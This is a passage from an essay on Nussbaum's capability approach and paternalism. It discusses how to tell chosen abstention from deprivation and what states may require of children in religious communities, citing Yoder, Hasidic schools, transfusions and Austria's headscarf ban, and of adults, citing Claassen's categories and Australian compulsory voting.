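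Only 1.8% of the sample, about two dozen people, were poor in all five years, so the five-year figures are mostly projected from shorter spells of poverty. The study also left out immigrants, and therefore many of the people whose religion or customs might have led them to refuse an item.

Burchardt reports in *One man's rags are another man's riches* that, in panel data, people whose incomes had fallen over several years were less satisfied than people with steady incomes, while those whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied. People seem to adapt to gains more easily than to losses. This fits the Swiss result that, at the same current income, each additional year in poverty raised the odds of being more satisfied with that income by 9.3%. The newly poor still remember what they had, so their complaints are a better guide to whether a functioning has been denied than the contentment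 of people who have been poor for years.

Surveys can still usefully ask people why they go without things. In *Poverty, preference or pensioners?*, Hick (2013) used the British Household Panel Survey to compare deprivation indices that did and did not take account of whether people went without something because they could not afford it. Including this question made the index more reliable and brought it closer to people's own sense of deprivation and to most objective signs of it. The exceptions were ill health and, on one of his two methods, income, which he attributes at least partly to the older age of people who are ill or poor. The question therefore improves the measure overall, but it misclassifies some of the people who have been poor longest.

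### Two ways to be wrong

Officials can mistake someone who abstains by choice for someone who is deprived, or the reverse. Treating everything that people lack as deprivation makes the first mistake more common and the second less common, while accepting every answer of "do not want" has the opposite effect. Other evidence can reduce one mistake without adding much to the other.

To avoid treating an abstainer as deprived, officials can look at when and how she goes without. A Muslim who fasts in Ramadan eats after sunset and returns to normal meals when the month ends, whereas a starving person eats whenever she can. *Reasoning about Development* (Wells 2013) uses Gandhi's "fast unto death" in 1932 to illustrate Sen's ideas. That fast was easy to recognise as a choice because Gandhi had announced what he was protesting against. Officials can also check whether richer members of the same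 community go without the same thing. If wealthy families at a temple avoid meat as often as poor ones do, the temple's teaching probably explains it better than the price of meat.

McKnight and colleagues recommend studying how "do not want" answers vary with income, which can expose deprivation. Suppose that 12% of the richest fifth say they do not want a week's holiday, compared with 30% of the poorest fifth. If taste for holidays does not depend on income, the extra 18 percentage points have another cause, most likely lack of money. Officials would then know how many of the poorest fifth's answers to doubt, but not which ones.

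For individuals, the best evidence does not depend on what people expect. Weight, height and a blood test would have revealed malnutrition in Andhra Pradesh when the women reported none. It also helps to ask whether people have an item before asking why they lack it, as the British survey has done for all age groups since 2023/24. Wives can be questioned without their husbands in the room. McKnight and colleagues suggest looking into whether surveys could question children aged 11 and over directly, because parents may be readier to say that a child does not want something than that they cannot afford it.

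The most informative evidence comes from making a real offer and seeing who accepts. If the canteen adds a kosher meal and the observant Jew eats it, he was not abstaining before. If the Muslim resident still skips lunch when it is free, she was probably abstaining. The offer must be on terms people can accept, and they may need time to learn what it involves, as the women in Andhra Pradesh did. Someone may also refuse because she fears her husband or neighbours, so a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance.

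How much proof officials need depends on whether they plan to offer something or to compel people. If they plan only to make an offer, they should lean towards assuming deprivation, because a nun can decline a meal, but failing to offer one could leave a hungry woman without food. If they plan to compel people, they should first have strong evidence that those people lacked a choice, because a mistake would override a genuine refusal.

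## What may be required of children in traditional and religious communities?

Nussbaum leaves adults free to decline to use their capabilities, but she does not give children the same freedom. She wants governments to require children to attend school and receive health care, and she supports an age of consent for sex that protects them "whether they like it or not". When a religious community rejects one of these requirements, the government has to overrule the parents, and sometimes the child too.

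### Two reasons for requiring functionings

Nussbaum gives two reasons for such requirements, and Schweiger and Graf quote the main passages in *Social Justice for Children* (2015). First, young children can't yet judge what they would lose by refusing, so their refusal carries less weight than an adult's. Second, adults have many of their capabilities only because of what they did as children. A girl who turns down the chance to learn to read at six will probably still be unable to read at sixteen. The philosopher Rutger Claassen calls requirements of this kind training.

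In her 2011 book, Nussbaum mentions only preparation. She adds that destroying a child's capabilities should be off-limits, but she leaves ordinary politics to deal with many of the dangerous things adults do.

Children's immaturity and the need to prepare them for adulthood usually support the same rules, but not always. A 15-year-old who understands her illness and has thought hard about her faith may be as able to decide about treatment as her parents are. If she is, immaturity gives no reason to overrule her, but the need to prepare her for adulthood still does, because she will have no adult capabilities if she dies. A five-year-old who wants to eat only cake at a party is immature, but one party will not affect her adult health, so preparing her for adulthood gives no reason to stop her.

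Preparation cannot by itself justify compulsion. A man of 40 who never learned to read would gain a central capability from lessons, yet Nussbaum would not force him to take them. Compelling a mature teenager therefore needs a further reason, which might be how much she would otherwise lose or that she could not change her mind later. She could die if she refuses a transfusion, whereas if she gives up chemistry at 15 she can take it up again at 20.

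Nussbaum accepts that requirements should loosen with age. In a 2012 article on children's rights, which Schweiger and Graf quote, she and the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon argue that children should have as much freedom to decide as their capacity for reasoned choice allows. They suggest that for adolescents this may include choices about religion, sex and reproduction, and custody.

### Functionings first, capabilities later

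Nussbaum treats what children do mainly as a means to what they will be able to do as adults. Schweiger and Graf hold that justice owes children the functionings themselves, up to a threshold in each important area of life. As children grow, opportunities come to matter more, and by adulthood the state should no longer impose functionings on people who do not want them.

They give several reasons. A toddler gains nothing from many options, and having to choose among them could burden her. People whose parents let them leave school at seven, or never took them to the dentist, would later have good reason to blame those parents. A child's life also matters while she is living it. Schweiger and Graf want justice to protect both a child's well-being now and her "well-becoming", meaning how her life will go later.

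Schweiger and Graf's view differs from Nussbaum's in the case of a child who will die of an illness before adulthood. Preparing the child for adult life cannot be a reason to feed her, comfort her or play with her. Schweiger and Graf hold that she is entitled to food, comfort and play now, which seems right.

Their view also changes what officials should check. If an adult leaves her lunch at the town canteen, officials need to know whether she could have eaten it, but if a small child regularly goes without lunch, they should act even if someone offered her one. This leaves room for religious practice, since the child is owed adequate nourishment, not every meal. Islamic law does not oblige children to fast before puberty, but many try it for a day or part of a day, and a healthy 12-year-old who does so stays well above any sensible threshold for nourishment.

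The view that the state owes children functionings rather than opportunities is hard to defend if it covers all ten of Nussbaum's central capabilities. Her list includes religious exercise, so the state would have to make children pray. It also includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, and a state that owed children the functioning would be monstrous. Schweiger and Graf say that a list for children needs its own selection, and much depends on what is selected. Health, basic education and safety belong on it because nearly every adult life needs them, but prayer does not, because it is not for the state to decide whether a child should have a faith.

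Schweiger and Graf choose among functionings using two ideas from the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit. A "fertile functioning", such as good health, improves many other parts of a person's life, while a "corrosive disadvantage", such as childhood abuse, damages many other parts. Whether something is fertile or corrosive is an empirical question, so a government that requires a functioning for its later benefits should have evidence of those benefits.

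### Does incapacity justify treating children differently?

Some philosophers doubt that immaturity justifies as much as people usually think it does. In *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, Godwin (2020) imagines two patients, aged 12 and 42, with the same infected foot. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics and a 99% chance with amputation. Both understand the odds, and both would rather take the risk than lose the foot. Most people think the doctor must respect the older patient's decision but may override the younger one's.

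Godwin asks what justifies coercing the child but not the 42-year-old. The man's superior judgment did not lead him to a better decision, since he made the same one as the child. If poor judgment justifies coercing the child, it should also justify coercing an adult whose judgment is just as poor. Anyone who rejects coercing the adult has to explain why poor judgment is enough to justify coercing the child.

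She argues that the usual explanations distinguish infants from everyone else better than they distinguish children from adults. In one experiment she cites, researchers described a future situation to young children and asked what they would need to take with them. About 74% of three-year-olds and 97% of five-year-olds chose correctly. Adults, meanwhile, often plan badly and give in to temptation, and their convictions are not always settled. In a 2009 American survey, about half of the respondents had changed their religion, and more had done so as adults than as minors.

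Godwin disputes the argument that age limits are needed because officials can't test everyone. She says governments already test each driver and hold a hearing before they declare an adult incompetent. She thinks the main harm of paternalism is the humiliation and anguish of having one's will overridden, and that children suffer it too. People who think coercing a child does no harm are, in her view, giving the child's interests less weight than an adult's.

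Godwin's argument weakens the case from immaturity more than the case from preparation. The 42-year-old draws on an education he has already had when he refuses the surgeon, but a child who refuses to go to school is refusing the education that would equip her to make such decisions. Godwin could point to the man of 40 who can't read. The reply is that people learn some things more easily when young and have longer to use them, which is only a difference of degree. Such a difference supports requirements that weaken gradually, as Schweiger and Graf propose, and not a sudden change on an eighteenth birthday.

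Godwin argues that children always lose something when they are coerced, though she does not conclude that coercing them is always wrong. If she is right, a government needs to show that a requirement does a child enough good to outweigh the loss, and it should listen to the child more as the child gets older.

### The right to an open future

In his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child has some rights that she can't use yet, and that adults hold them in trust until she can. Adults can violate these rights in advance. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to do so later. Feinberg thought parents could do something similar by raising a child in a way that closed off choices she would otherwise have had as an adult.

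One could read the right as requiring the largest possible number of options. That would favour the majority's way of life almost every time. Suppose that an Amish upbringing and an ordinary one lead to these two sets:

A = {Amish life, a few kinds of work outside}

B = {many kinds of work outside}

A mainstream upbringing gives children more options than an Amish one, but it doesn't include all the options an Amish upbringing gives. Outsiders occasionally join the Amish, but few people who grew up with cars and telephones manage it. A state that only counted options would always choose the mainstream upbringing, and would take Amish life away from children who might have wanted it.

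A better approach is to set a threshold, as Nussbaum does for capabilities. By adulthood, a child should be able to live decently outside her community and still be able to live within it. Good requirements protect both abilities, and most hard cases concern requirements that protect one but somewhat weaken the other.

### Amish and Hasidic schooling

In the late 1960s Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16. Three Amish fathers took their children out at 14 and 15, after the eighth grade, and a court fined each father five dollars. The fathers believed high school taught competition and worldly success at the age when their children should be learning farm work, housekeeping and humility. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. The majority accepted that two more years of school would do serious harm to the Amish religion, and found that the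 Amish trained their teenagers well for adult life in the community.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children had testified about her own views. Frieda Yoder said that she herself objected to high school on religious grounds, so he agreed with the ruling about her father. He thought the courts should find out what the other two wanted. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future*, calls the case a test of Feinberg's right and reads it as the story of a 15-year-old who had no say in her education.

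Nussbaum treats *Yoder* as a hard case. In *Women and Human Development* she argues that a state may place a heavy burden on religion only for a compelling reason, and that protecting the central capabilities always counts as one. She also writes that the state may legitimately require both primary and secondary education, which weighs against the parents. In the parents' favor, the Amish children had already had eight years of school, and Feinberg thought the difference between eight years and ten was too small to bar anybody from many careers.

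Requiring Amish children to attend the first eight grades protects both their freedom to leave the community and their freedom to stay. They learn to read, write and do arithmetic, which they need on a farm as much as in a city, and most Amish parents want them to. The last two years of compulsory schooling add to the freedom to leave, but if the fathers were right, they reduce the freedom to stay, because teenagers learn Amish work by doing it. A person who leaves at 20 can make up some of the missed schooling, but it is harder to make up missed training in the Amish way of life.

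The ruling looks harder to defend now than it did in 1972, when a person without a high school diploma could more easily find a decent job. It has also affected girls and boys differently. Outside the community, carpentry pays much better than housekeeping, so a young woman who wants to leave has fewer ways to support herself than her brother.

Some Hasidic schools in New York raise the same issue more sharply. Hasidic Jews belong to a strictly Orthodox movement, and many of their boys spend most of the school day studying religious texts with teachers who speak Yiddish. State law requires private schools to offer an education "substantially equivalent" to that of public schools. In 2015 former pupils and parents complained that dozens of schools in New York City fell short of this standard. In 2022 The New York Times reported that more than a thousand boys at one large Hasidic school had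 taken the state's reading and mathematics tests and all had failed.

The state adopted rules in 2022 to enforce the old requirement, and in 2023 the city found that 18 schools did not meet it. New York's highest court upheld the rules in June 2025, but a month earlier the legislature had given private schools easier ways to show that they comply and several years to phase some of them in. The sons of families who had hoped for quick changes will probably finish school before those changes happen.

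The Amish case gives weak support to Hasidic schools that teach boys little English, because the Amish children could already read and write it. A Hasidic man who can't read and write English will find it hard to leave his community. If he stays, he will find it hard to support a large family, read a lease or talk to a doctor who doesn't know Yiddish. An hour or two a day of English and arithmetic would leave most of the day for religious study, so requiring it protects both the freedom to leave and the freedom to live a religious life. Hasidic girls tend to receive more secular teaching than boys, since the community does not expect them to study the Talmud, and most of them remain observant.

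The requirement weakens the community's separation from its neighbours, which some leaders value in itself. But they should not be allowed to secure that separation by keeping a boy from learning the language of the country he lives in. In Quebec, Yochonon Lowen and Clara Wasserstein, a couple who had left a Hasidic community, asked a court to declare that the province had failed to give them the education it owed them. The court dismissed the case in 2020, after the province had tightened its rules. They were adults by then, so no ruling could have changed the schooling they received as children.

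### Lessons that parents object to

A parent may accept reading lessons but object to what the child reads. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County* (1987), Christian parents in Tennessee complained that a set of reading textbooks depicted witchcraft and taught that values are relative. A federal appeals court ruled for the schools, largely because requiring students to read about an idea did not require them to believe it.

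In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), by contrast, the Supreme Court sided with Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox Christian parents who had sued the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland. The board had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its primary school reading lessons, and had then stopped letting parents withdraw their children. By six votes to three, the justices held that the parents would probably win, and that until the case was over the schools must tell them when teachers planned to use such books and let them withdraw their children. The majority relied heavily on *Yoder*, and stressed that the pupils were young and that the books presented some moral views as right and others as wrong. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, warned that schools could not run if parents could object to any lesson that conflicted with their faith.

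Children's immaturity usually counts against parents in these disputes, but here it helped their case. A six-year-old who can't evaluate a religious teaching for herself can't evaluate her teacher's opinion of it either. A school should therefore be careful about telling small children that their parents' beliefs are wrong.

A child who misses a few storybooks can still learn to read, so giving parents a narrow right to withdraw their children does little damage to a child's freedom to leave the community. It does more harm to a gay pupil whose family condemns homosexuality, because the storybook might have been the first sign that he could live differently. Hearing the story would not stop another child from growing up to live as her parents do. The least intrusive requirement is that pupils learn the facts, including that same-sex couples can legally marry, and treat their classmates decently,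 which they can do without approving of same-sex relationships.

The danger is that judges could extend the ruling too far. If parents could withdraw a daughter from biology, or from every book in which a woman has a career, she would lose the kind of schooling that Nussbaum meant to protect with her argument about preparation.

### Transfusions, vaccines and a small child's fast to death

Jehovah's Witnesses believe the Bible forbids them to accept blood. Doctors generally respect an adult Witness's refusal of a transfusion. When parents refuse one for a young child who may die without it, courts in the United States, Britain and Canada routinely authorise it. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about a Witness whose young niece had been offering religious magazines in the street, the US Supreme Court wrote that parents "may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make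 martyrs of their children.

A life-saving blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses has the clearest justification of anything a state may require. It keeps the child alive to decide whether to keep or leave the faith. She can still become a devout Witness, and at 18 she can refuse the next transfusion.

Cases involving older children are harder. In the early 1990s English courts considered E, a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness who had leukaemia and refused blood. The judge found him intelligent, but thought he did not grasp how he would die, and authorised transfusions. E refused them once he turned 18, and died. In *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009) the Supreme Court of Canada considered a 14-year-old girl with internal bleeding. Psychiatrists had found that she understood her situation, but a judge had ordered a transfusion anyway. The Supreme Court upheld the law that the judge had applied,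 provided that judges give a young person's wishes more weight the more maturity she shows.

Although E's convictions turned out to be settled, his death does not prove the judge wrong, because the order only postponed his choice and another boy might have changed his mind. Godwin's point about coercion still applies, since the doctors repeatedly transfused E against his will and he regarded this as a grave wrong. A delay is easiest to justify when the treatment is short and will probably cure the patient. It is harder to justify when a 17-year-old faces months of forced treatment that he will be free to stop when he turns 18.

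Vaccination is a milder case because the child is usually healthy and the benefit is a lower risk of disease. In *Vaccination and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Feldman (2021) uses Feinberg's theory to argue that American states may be violating children's rights when they let parents refuse vaccines for non-medical reasons. A vaccinated child can take up any way of life that an unvaccinated one can, except one in which nobody has ever been vaccinated. Vaccination also protects other people's children, which is a non-paternalistic reason to require it.

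How a state enforces a school vaccination rule also matters. New York ended religious exemptions for schoolchildren in 2019 after a measles outbreak, and later fined Amish schools that admitted unvaccinated pupils. The Amish sued, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider their case in light of *Mahmoud*. If New York wins and the families still refuse vaccination, some children may miss out on schooling because of a rule meant to protect their health.

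In March 2025, three-year-old Viyana Jain died in Indore, in central India. She had a brain tumour that had returned after surgery. Her parents took her to a Jain monk and, on his advice, had her undergo santhara, a vow some Jains take near the end of their lives to stop eating and drinking until death. She died the same day. A record book later certified her as the youngest person to have taken the vow. In May 2025 the Madhya Pradesh High Court began to consider a petition to prohibit the practice for children, and asked the central and state governments to respond.

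Indian courts have disagreed about whether adults may take the vow. Whatever the answer, it does not carry over to Viyana. Unlike the person fasting in Sen's example, she had no choice about eating. Jain teaching itself expects a person to take the vow knowingly and by choice, which a girl of three could not do. Her parents made the vow in her name, and she went without food because they had decided that she should.

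The need to prepare children for adulthood gives little guidance here, because she may have had no adulthood ahead of her. Schweiger and Graf's view fits the case better. She was entitled to food, water, comfort and relief from pain for as long as she could benefit from them. Doctors need not treat a dying child to the last possible hour. Parents everywhere sometimes agree with doctors to stop treatment that only prolongs suffering, and a small child who can no longer swallow should not be force-fed. Such decisions depend on what is best for the child, whereas the religious merit of the vow was a different kind of reason, which she could not share.

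Prohibiting young children from taking the vow would not reduce their freedom to live as Jains. A girl could still take it in old age if the law then allowed it.

### Headscarves in Austrian schools

Since 1 September 2026, Austria has prohibited girls under 14 from wearing Islamic headscarves at school. According to Reuters' *Austrian Constitutional Court will rule on headscarf ban next year, it says* (2026), a school must first talk with a girl who defies the ban, and the authorities can eventually impose a fine of 150 to 800 euros. The law's stated purpose is to secure children's best possible development and especially to promote girls' self-determination, equality and visibility (gesetzefinden.at, 2026).

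The Austrian government offers both of Nussbaum's reasons. In explanatory notes published by Parliament, it says that children under 14 may not be mature enough to judge the religious and social meaning of symbolic clothing, and that schools should open the way to a self-determined life.

Immaturity is a weak reason for the ban. A girl of ten may not fully understand what a headscarf means, but the same is true of a boy's skullcap or a cross on a chain, which the law allows. In December 2020 Austria's Constitutional Court struck down a similar ban for younger pupils, finding that it discriminated against Muslims and that the state must be neutral towards religions. Verfassungsblog's *Lifting the Veil?* (2025) explains that the European Court of Human Rights lets states keep religious symbols out of schools, but doubts that the new law will survive in Austria, because it too targets only one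 religion's dress.

Preparing girls for adulthood is not a much stronger reason for a ban. A girl who doesn't learn to read will find it hard to catch up later, but a girl who wears a scarf at 12 can take it off at 18 unless her family or neighbours prevent her. A ban could help girls whose families do prevent them, by giving them some hours a day without the scarf. To justify applying it to every girl, the government would need to show that such pressure is common, or that wearing a scarf in childhood makes it much harder to stop later. Klagsverband (2025), an Austrian association that litigates against discrimination, objected that the expert statement the government relied on for the draft law was not public, so nobody could check it.

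The ban also works against its aim for girls who want to wear the scarf. The Österreichischer Frauenring (2025), a federation of women's organisations, asked how a ban imposed by others could promote young women's self-determination. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, called the draft self-contradictory. If practice in childhood builds adult abilities, that applies to religious practice too. The women Mahmood met in Cairo became modest by behaving modestly. A girl who is not allowed to cover her hair at school loses some of that practice, so the ban makes it slightly harder for her to live traditionally.

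The ban may not make it easier for her to leave either. DW reported that when the court struck down the earlier ban, it warned that the law might limit Muslim girls' access to education. Parents who strongly object may try to keep a daughter at home, where she would meet fewer people who live differently, and this would harm her much more than the ban could help her.

Early figures suggest that most families have complied. The education minister told the national broadcaster in September 2026 that schools had reported about 80 girls nationwide, fewer than he had expected. This figure does not show how many of the other girls had been pressured to wear a scarf, or how many were glad to take it off. In the western state of Vorarlberg, schools had reported 18 cases by early November, according to *So lange bleibt das Kopftuchverbot an Schulen mindestens* (Hämmerle, 2026). Officials there had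 held 16 talks with parents, and 12 cases had gone to the district authorities for a penalty. Some people had been reported more than once because they thought the law was wrong and were willing to pay. A teachers' representative said that teachers would apply the law but did not want to be its enforcement officers.

Five girls aged 9 to 12 and their parents have challenged the ban. The court rejected their first applications in July because the law was not yet in force, according to the Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Kopftuch Zulässigkeit Datenträger Asylverfahren*. It discussed the ban in October without deciding, and its secretary general told Hämmerle that he expected no ruling before the session that begins in late February 2027. The ban will therefore apply for most of the school year.

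A narrower policy would fit Nussbaum's argument better. Teachers already have to talk with a girl who comes to school in a scarf. They could use the conversation to find out whether someone is forcing her to wear it, speak to her without her parents present, and call in child protection workers if she is afraid. This would help girls who want to take the scarf off and let those who want to keep it on continue their lessons.

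## When may adults be made to function, or stopped from giving up a capability for good?

An Austrian girl may wear a headscarf to school once she turns 14, because the law then treats her as able to judge for herself. Nussbaum would also let adults decide for themselves about food, sex, politics and religion. Yet liberal governments make adults wear seat belts and serve on juries, and their courts won't enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. A government that aims only to secure capabilities needs to justify each of these rules.

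### Five reasons to require a functioning

In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) asks how many such rules a capability theory would lead to. He calls a theory paternalist to the extent that it requires governments to promote particular functionings instead of the matching capabilities. Capability theorists usually reply that this would be the exception. Claassen examines what Nussbaum wrote about exceptions and arrives at five categories that he thinks a capability theory can hardly avoid. Here they are with an everyday example of each:

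| Category | The government's reason | Example | Already in Nussbaum? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incapacity | The person cannot make the choice | Carers see that a man with advanced dementia eats | No |
| Training | People acquire a capability by practising it | Children must go to school | Yes |
| Support | One functioning sustains other capabilities | Miners must wear masks, because lung disease would also cost them work and play | Yes |
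| Surrender | Someone wants to give up a capability for good | Courts refuse to enforce a contract of slavery | Yes |
| Participation | A practice survives only if enough people take part | Citizens must serve on juries | No |

Nussbaum had argued for the categories of training, support and surrender in *Women and Human Development*. Incapacity is the smaller of the two additions, because she already thought young children can't judge what they are refusing. As a separate category, it also covers adults.

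Surrender differs from the other cases because the state only stops the would-be slave from closing off his future choices, without making him do anything.

### How the exceptions could spread

Claassen warns that some of these categories could expand until governments were promoting functionings everywhere. The incapacity category should stay small, since most adults can make their own choices, and the surrender category covers only people who want to give up a capability for good. The training, support and participation categories have no such limit.

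People learn to read by reading, and Nussbaum accepts that they may lose an ability when they have no chance to use it. They can also lose it by ignoring the chance. If a government owes a woman the ability to follow a political argument at 70, and she will lose it unless she reads a newspaper now and then, the reason for sending her to school at 7 is also a reason for making her read at 50. The same could be true of walking, arithmetic and perhaps getting on with other people.

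Health supports everything else on Nussbaum's list, but it is not the only item that supports others. Lonely people tend to be less healthy, and people who never rest find it harder to think. With ten capabilities, there are 90 ways (10 × 9) one might help sustain another. If each item strongly supported just one other, the government would have a reason to require every functioning on the list.

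The need for participation can also justify a great deal of compulsion. Elections, juries and minority languages fail for everyone if too few people take part. In the small town that had twelve observant Jewish men, the state could have kept the communal service going by forcing the three who left to come back and pray. Almost nobody would accept that, but the argument for it has the same form as the argument for compulsory jury service.

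If a government applied all three reasons to their full extent, the first people affected would be those who abstain. It would make hermits meet people, workaholics take holidays and people who are fasting eat.

### What could hold them back

Claassen argues that three things determine how far a capability theory goes in promoting functionings rather than capabilities: how high it sets its thresholds, how long its list is, and how it treats people who are responsible for losing a capability.

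The height of the threshold matters most for training. Suppose that an adult who gives up reading can still follow the label on a medicine bottle after ten years, but not a rental contract. The state has no reason to make her practise if the threshold is being able to read the label, but she may have to keep reading all her life if it is being able to read the contract. Nussbaum wants demanding thresholds, so they do little to limit how much practice her theory could require.

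A shorter list of capabilities generally leaves fewer functionings for the state to require, though one broad capability may require as much of people as several narrow ones. Three capabilities have only six possible links of support between them, compared with 90 for ten. Claassen's later theory has a single capability, navigational agency, but people need food, health, schooling and property to move freely between social practices, so a government could still find reasons to promote many functionings.

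The hardest question is how far people are responsible for capabilities they lose through their own choices. A motorcyclist who refuses to wear a helmet may crash and lose the ability to walk. If the state must bring him back above the threshold of capability whatever it costs, it has a reason to make him wear the helmet. If it owes him nothing because he took the risk, it has no such reason, but it abandons him. Nussbaum's theory seems to rule out abandoning him, because it requires every citizen to be above every threshold. A state could still pay for his care and let other people ride without helmets, just as it can rescue injured climbers without closing the mountain. But it would then have to accept that some people will fall below a threshold permanently.

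### Nussbaum's change of mind

In 2000 Nussbaum thought governments may sometimes promote functionings among adults because some capabilities are crucial to all the others. *Policy Without Paternalism* (Begon 2013) lists four areas where Nussbaum allowed this: health, affiliation, practical reason and dignity. On health, Nussbaum defended safety rules on the grounds that health is good whether or not a person chooses it, so a government may bypass choice to some extent. She was also willing to discourage tobacco and alcohol. On affiliation, she found a life without concern for others frightening to imagine, and remarked that even hermits show concern by praying for people. She thought a state may require citizens to show some concern for each other by paying taxes and obeying the law.

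By 2011 Nussbaum had become much stricter about leaving functioning to individual choice. She rejected Arneson's view that governments should use their power to make people live healthily, because she and Sen place a high value on choice. Her one exception was that a government may not make respectful treatment optional.

The change is smaller than it looks, because she leaves a good deal to ordinary politics. She says slavery should be illegal even under a voluntary contract. She thinks her theory gives little guidance on organ sales, hard drugs and risky sports, and she finds reasonable safety rules plausible unless a ban would make people's lives incompatible with human dignity. A country that prohibited boxing without gloves would probably be within its rights. In 2011 she withdrew the reason to promote health that she had given governments in 2000, but she left them free to regulate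 many of the same activities.

Claassen worked mostly from the earlier texts, so his account of what Nussbaum recommends on health is partly out of date, but his argument doesn't depend on her recommendations. She still wants every citizen above ten demanding thresholds and still accepts that abilities fade without use. Some adults will fall below a threshold through their own choices, and a government must then compel them, keep offering help, or accept the shortfall.

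Nussbaum could answer that a threshold measures opportunity, so a smoker who can get help to stop has what the state owes him, whether or not he accepts the help. This answer works while he is still fairly well. Once his lungs are too damaged for him to leave his flat, he lacks the capability to work, travel and meet people, and offering him help to stop smoking no longer restores that capability. Claassen's argument therefore still applies to health, most strongly to losses that doctors can't repair.

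### Must people already be healthy?

The philosopher Per-Anders Tengland thinks Nussbaum puts health in the wrong place. His *Health and capabilities* (2019) defines health to include basic abilities (such as walking, seeing, thinking and feeling emotions), a certain kind of well-being, and the bodily and psychological processes that sustain both.

He distinguishes two meanings of "being able to". A person may be able to read now, or may only be able to learn. For some capabilities the second is enough, since someone who could train as a teacher arguably has the opportunity to teach. It isn't enough for health, because a society that leaves its young adults ill and offers them a chance to recover has not done enough for them. People also don't hold health in reserve, as they do an unused qualification, since someone who can see and think is already seeing and thinking.

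Tengland also argues that every other capability includes some health, because nobody can play, vote or look for work without a working mind and some physical abilities. He concludes that a decent degree of health belongs on a separate list of functionings. People should have it by the time they come of age, unless they were born with a condition that prevents it. After that, each person decides whether to stay healthy, and the state owes them the real possibility of doing so.

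This is a much weaker conclusion than Arneson's. It gives the state a reason to look after children's health but no reason to make a fasting adult eat. Nussbaum could accept most of it, because she already counts bodily health among a person's internal capabilities, so the disagreement is partly about words. Tengland notes, though, that if adults are left to choose, those who freely live in unhealthy ways will probably lose many of their capabilities over time, so a liberal government can't guarantee all adults a minimum for life. Nussbaum can therefore promise only that each citizen will either still be able to use her opportunities or have freely given them up.

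Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, objects more generally that the idea of a capability is itself an obstacle to avoiding paternalism by separating capabilities from functionings. Tengland's account of health partly supports him, since nobody has capabilities without some achieved states of body and mind. It doesn't follow that a person needs every functioning. As Tengland says, someone could be indifferent to politics and to other species all their life and still do most of the other things on the list.

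### Rules that protect other people

Begon denies that a government may ever require a functioning for an adult's own good. She follows the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin in defining paternalism by its motive. A government is paternalist if it interferes in a choice that is properly someone else's because it trusts its own judgment over hers. The same rule can therefore be paternalist or not, depending on why the government imposes it.

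Begon then argues that most of the rules Nussbaum defended in 2000 have other reasons. A shop must mop up spills so that customers don't slip, but people aren't required to mop their own kitchen floors. Bans on smoking in public places protect non-smokers. If governments cared about health regardless of what people want, she argues, they would make self-harm a crime and never let patients refuse treatment. Anti-smoking campaigns use persuasion, which she doesn't count as paternalism.

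She treats taxes the same way. A man who pays grudgingly shows no concern for anybody, so the tax has not made him perform the functioning of affiliation. He has to pay because other people depend on what the state provides.

Begon's explanation fits spills and taxes well, but it fits seat belts less well, because the risk falls mostly on the person not wearing one. She would allow the state to interfere when a choice isn't voluntary, and many people who drive without a belt have forgotten it. But a man who has thought about the risk and hates the belt is choosing voluntarily, and on her view the state should leave him alone. Police can't tell these drivers apart at the roadside, which is a practical reason for one rule with a small fine. It is a fairly good reason, since wearing a belt is a very small burden for almost everybody.

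When a safety rule is a heavy burden on someone, the state can exempt them. Since 1976 British law has let Sikhs who wear turbans ride motorcycles without a helmet. This exemption makes sense if the state thinks that riders may decide about their own safety when something important to them is at stake, though it is then hard to explain why only Sikhs may decide. The exemption would be odd if the helmet rule existed because riders can't judge risks, since wearing a turban doesn't make a rider better at judging them.

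### Compulsory voting in Australia

Nussbaum said in 2003 that a law compelling the Amish to vote would violate their religion. Australia has compelled its citizens to vote in federal elections since 1924, but it excuses those who believe they have a religious duty to abstain.

Australian law makes voting a duty. After an election, officials write to people who didn't vote, who must then give a good reason or pay 20 Australian dollars. A court can impose a larger fine on anyone who does neither. Turnout among registered voters was about 59% in 1922, before voting was compulsory, and about 91% in 1925. It has stayed near or above 90% since.

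Under the statute, a person who believes it is her religious duty to abstain also has a valid and sufficient reason for not voting. Christadelphians, a small Christian group whose members stay out of politics, can rely on this, as can Jehovah's Witnesses. Elections are held on Saturdays, so people whose faith keeps them away from the polls that day, such as Orthodox Jews, may vote early or by post.

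Compulsory voting belongs in Claassen's category of participation if its purpose is to make elections represent everyone. There is some evidence that it changes who benefits. Anthony Fowler, in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (2013), found that Australia's law raised the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 percentage points, and that the country spent more on pensions afterwards. The people who had stayed at home seem to have been poorer on average, and governments took more notice of them once they voted. If a government instead defends the law as a way to make people better citizens, the duty is paternalist.

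The reason for requiring people to function also affects how much room there is for conscientious objection. Suppose that a district has 1,000 people, that 850 must vote for the result to represent them fairly, and that only 600 would vote without a law. If 20 people have a religious objection, the state can excuse them all and still find 850 voters among the other 980. If the duty to vote existed for each voter's own good, it would apply to those 20 as much as to anyone else. Participation is therefore the easiest of Claassen's reasons to combine with abstention, but only while few people abstain.

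The Australian exemption is too narrow in one respect. Ernest Judd, a socialist, refused to vote because every candidate supported capitalism, and in 1926 the High Court ruled, with one judge dissenting, that this was not a valid reason. Since the ballot is secret, Judd could have handed in a blank paper and, for practical purposes, obeyed the law. That option helps someone who dislikes the candidates, but not an anarchist who thinks that turning up is already taking part, and whose objection may be as serious as a Christadelphian's. Nussbaum's argument also protects people who abstain for non-religious reasons, so it supports a wider exemption than Australia's.

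### Giving up a capability for good

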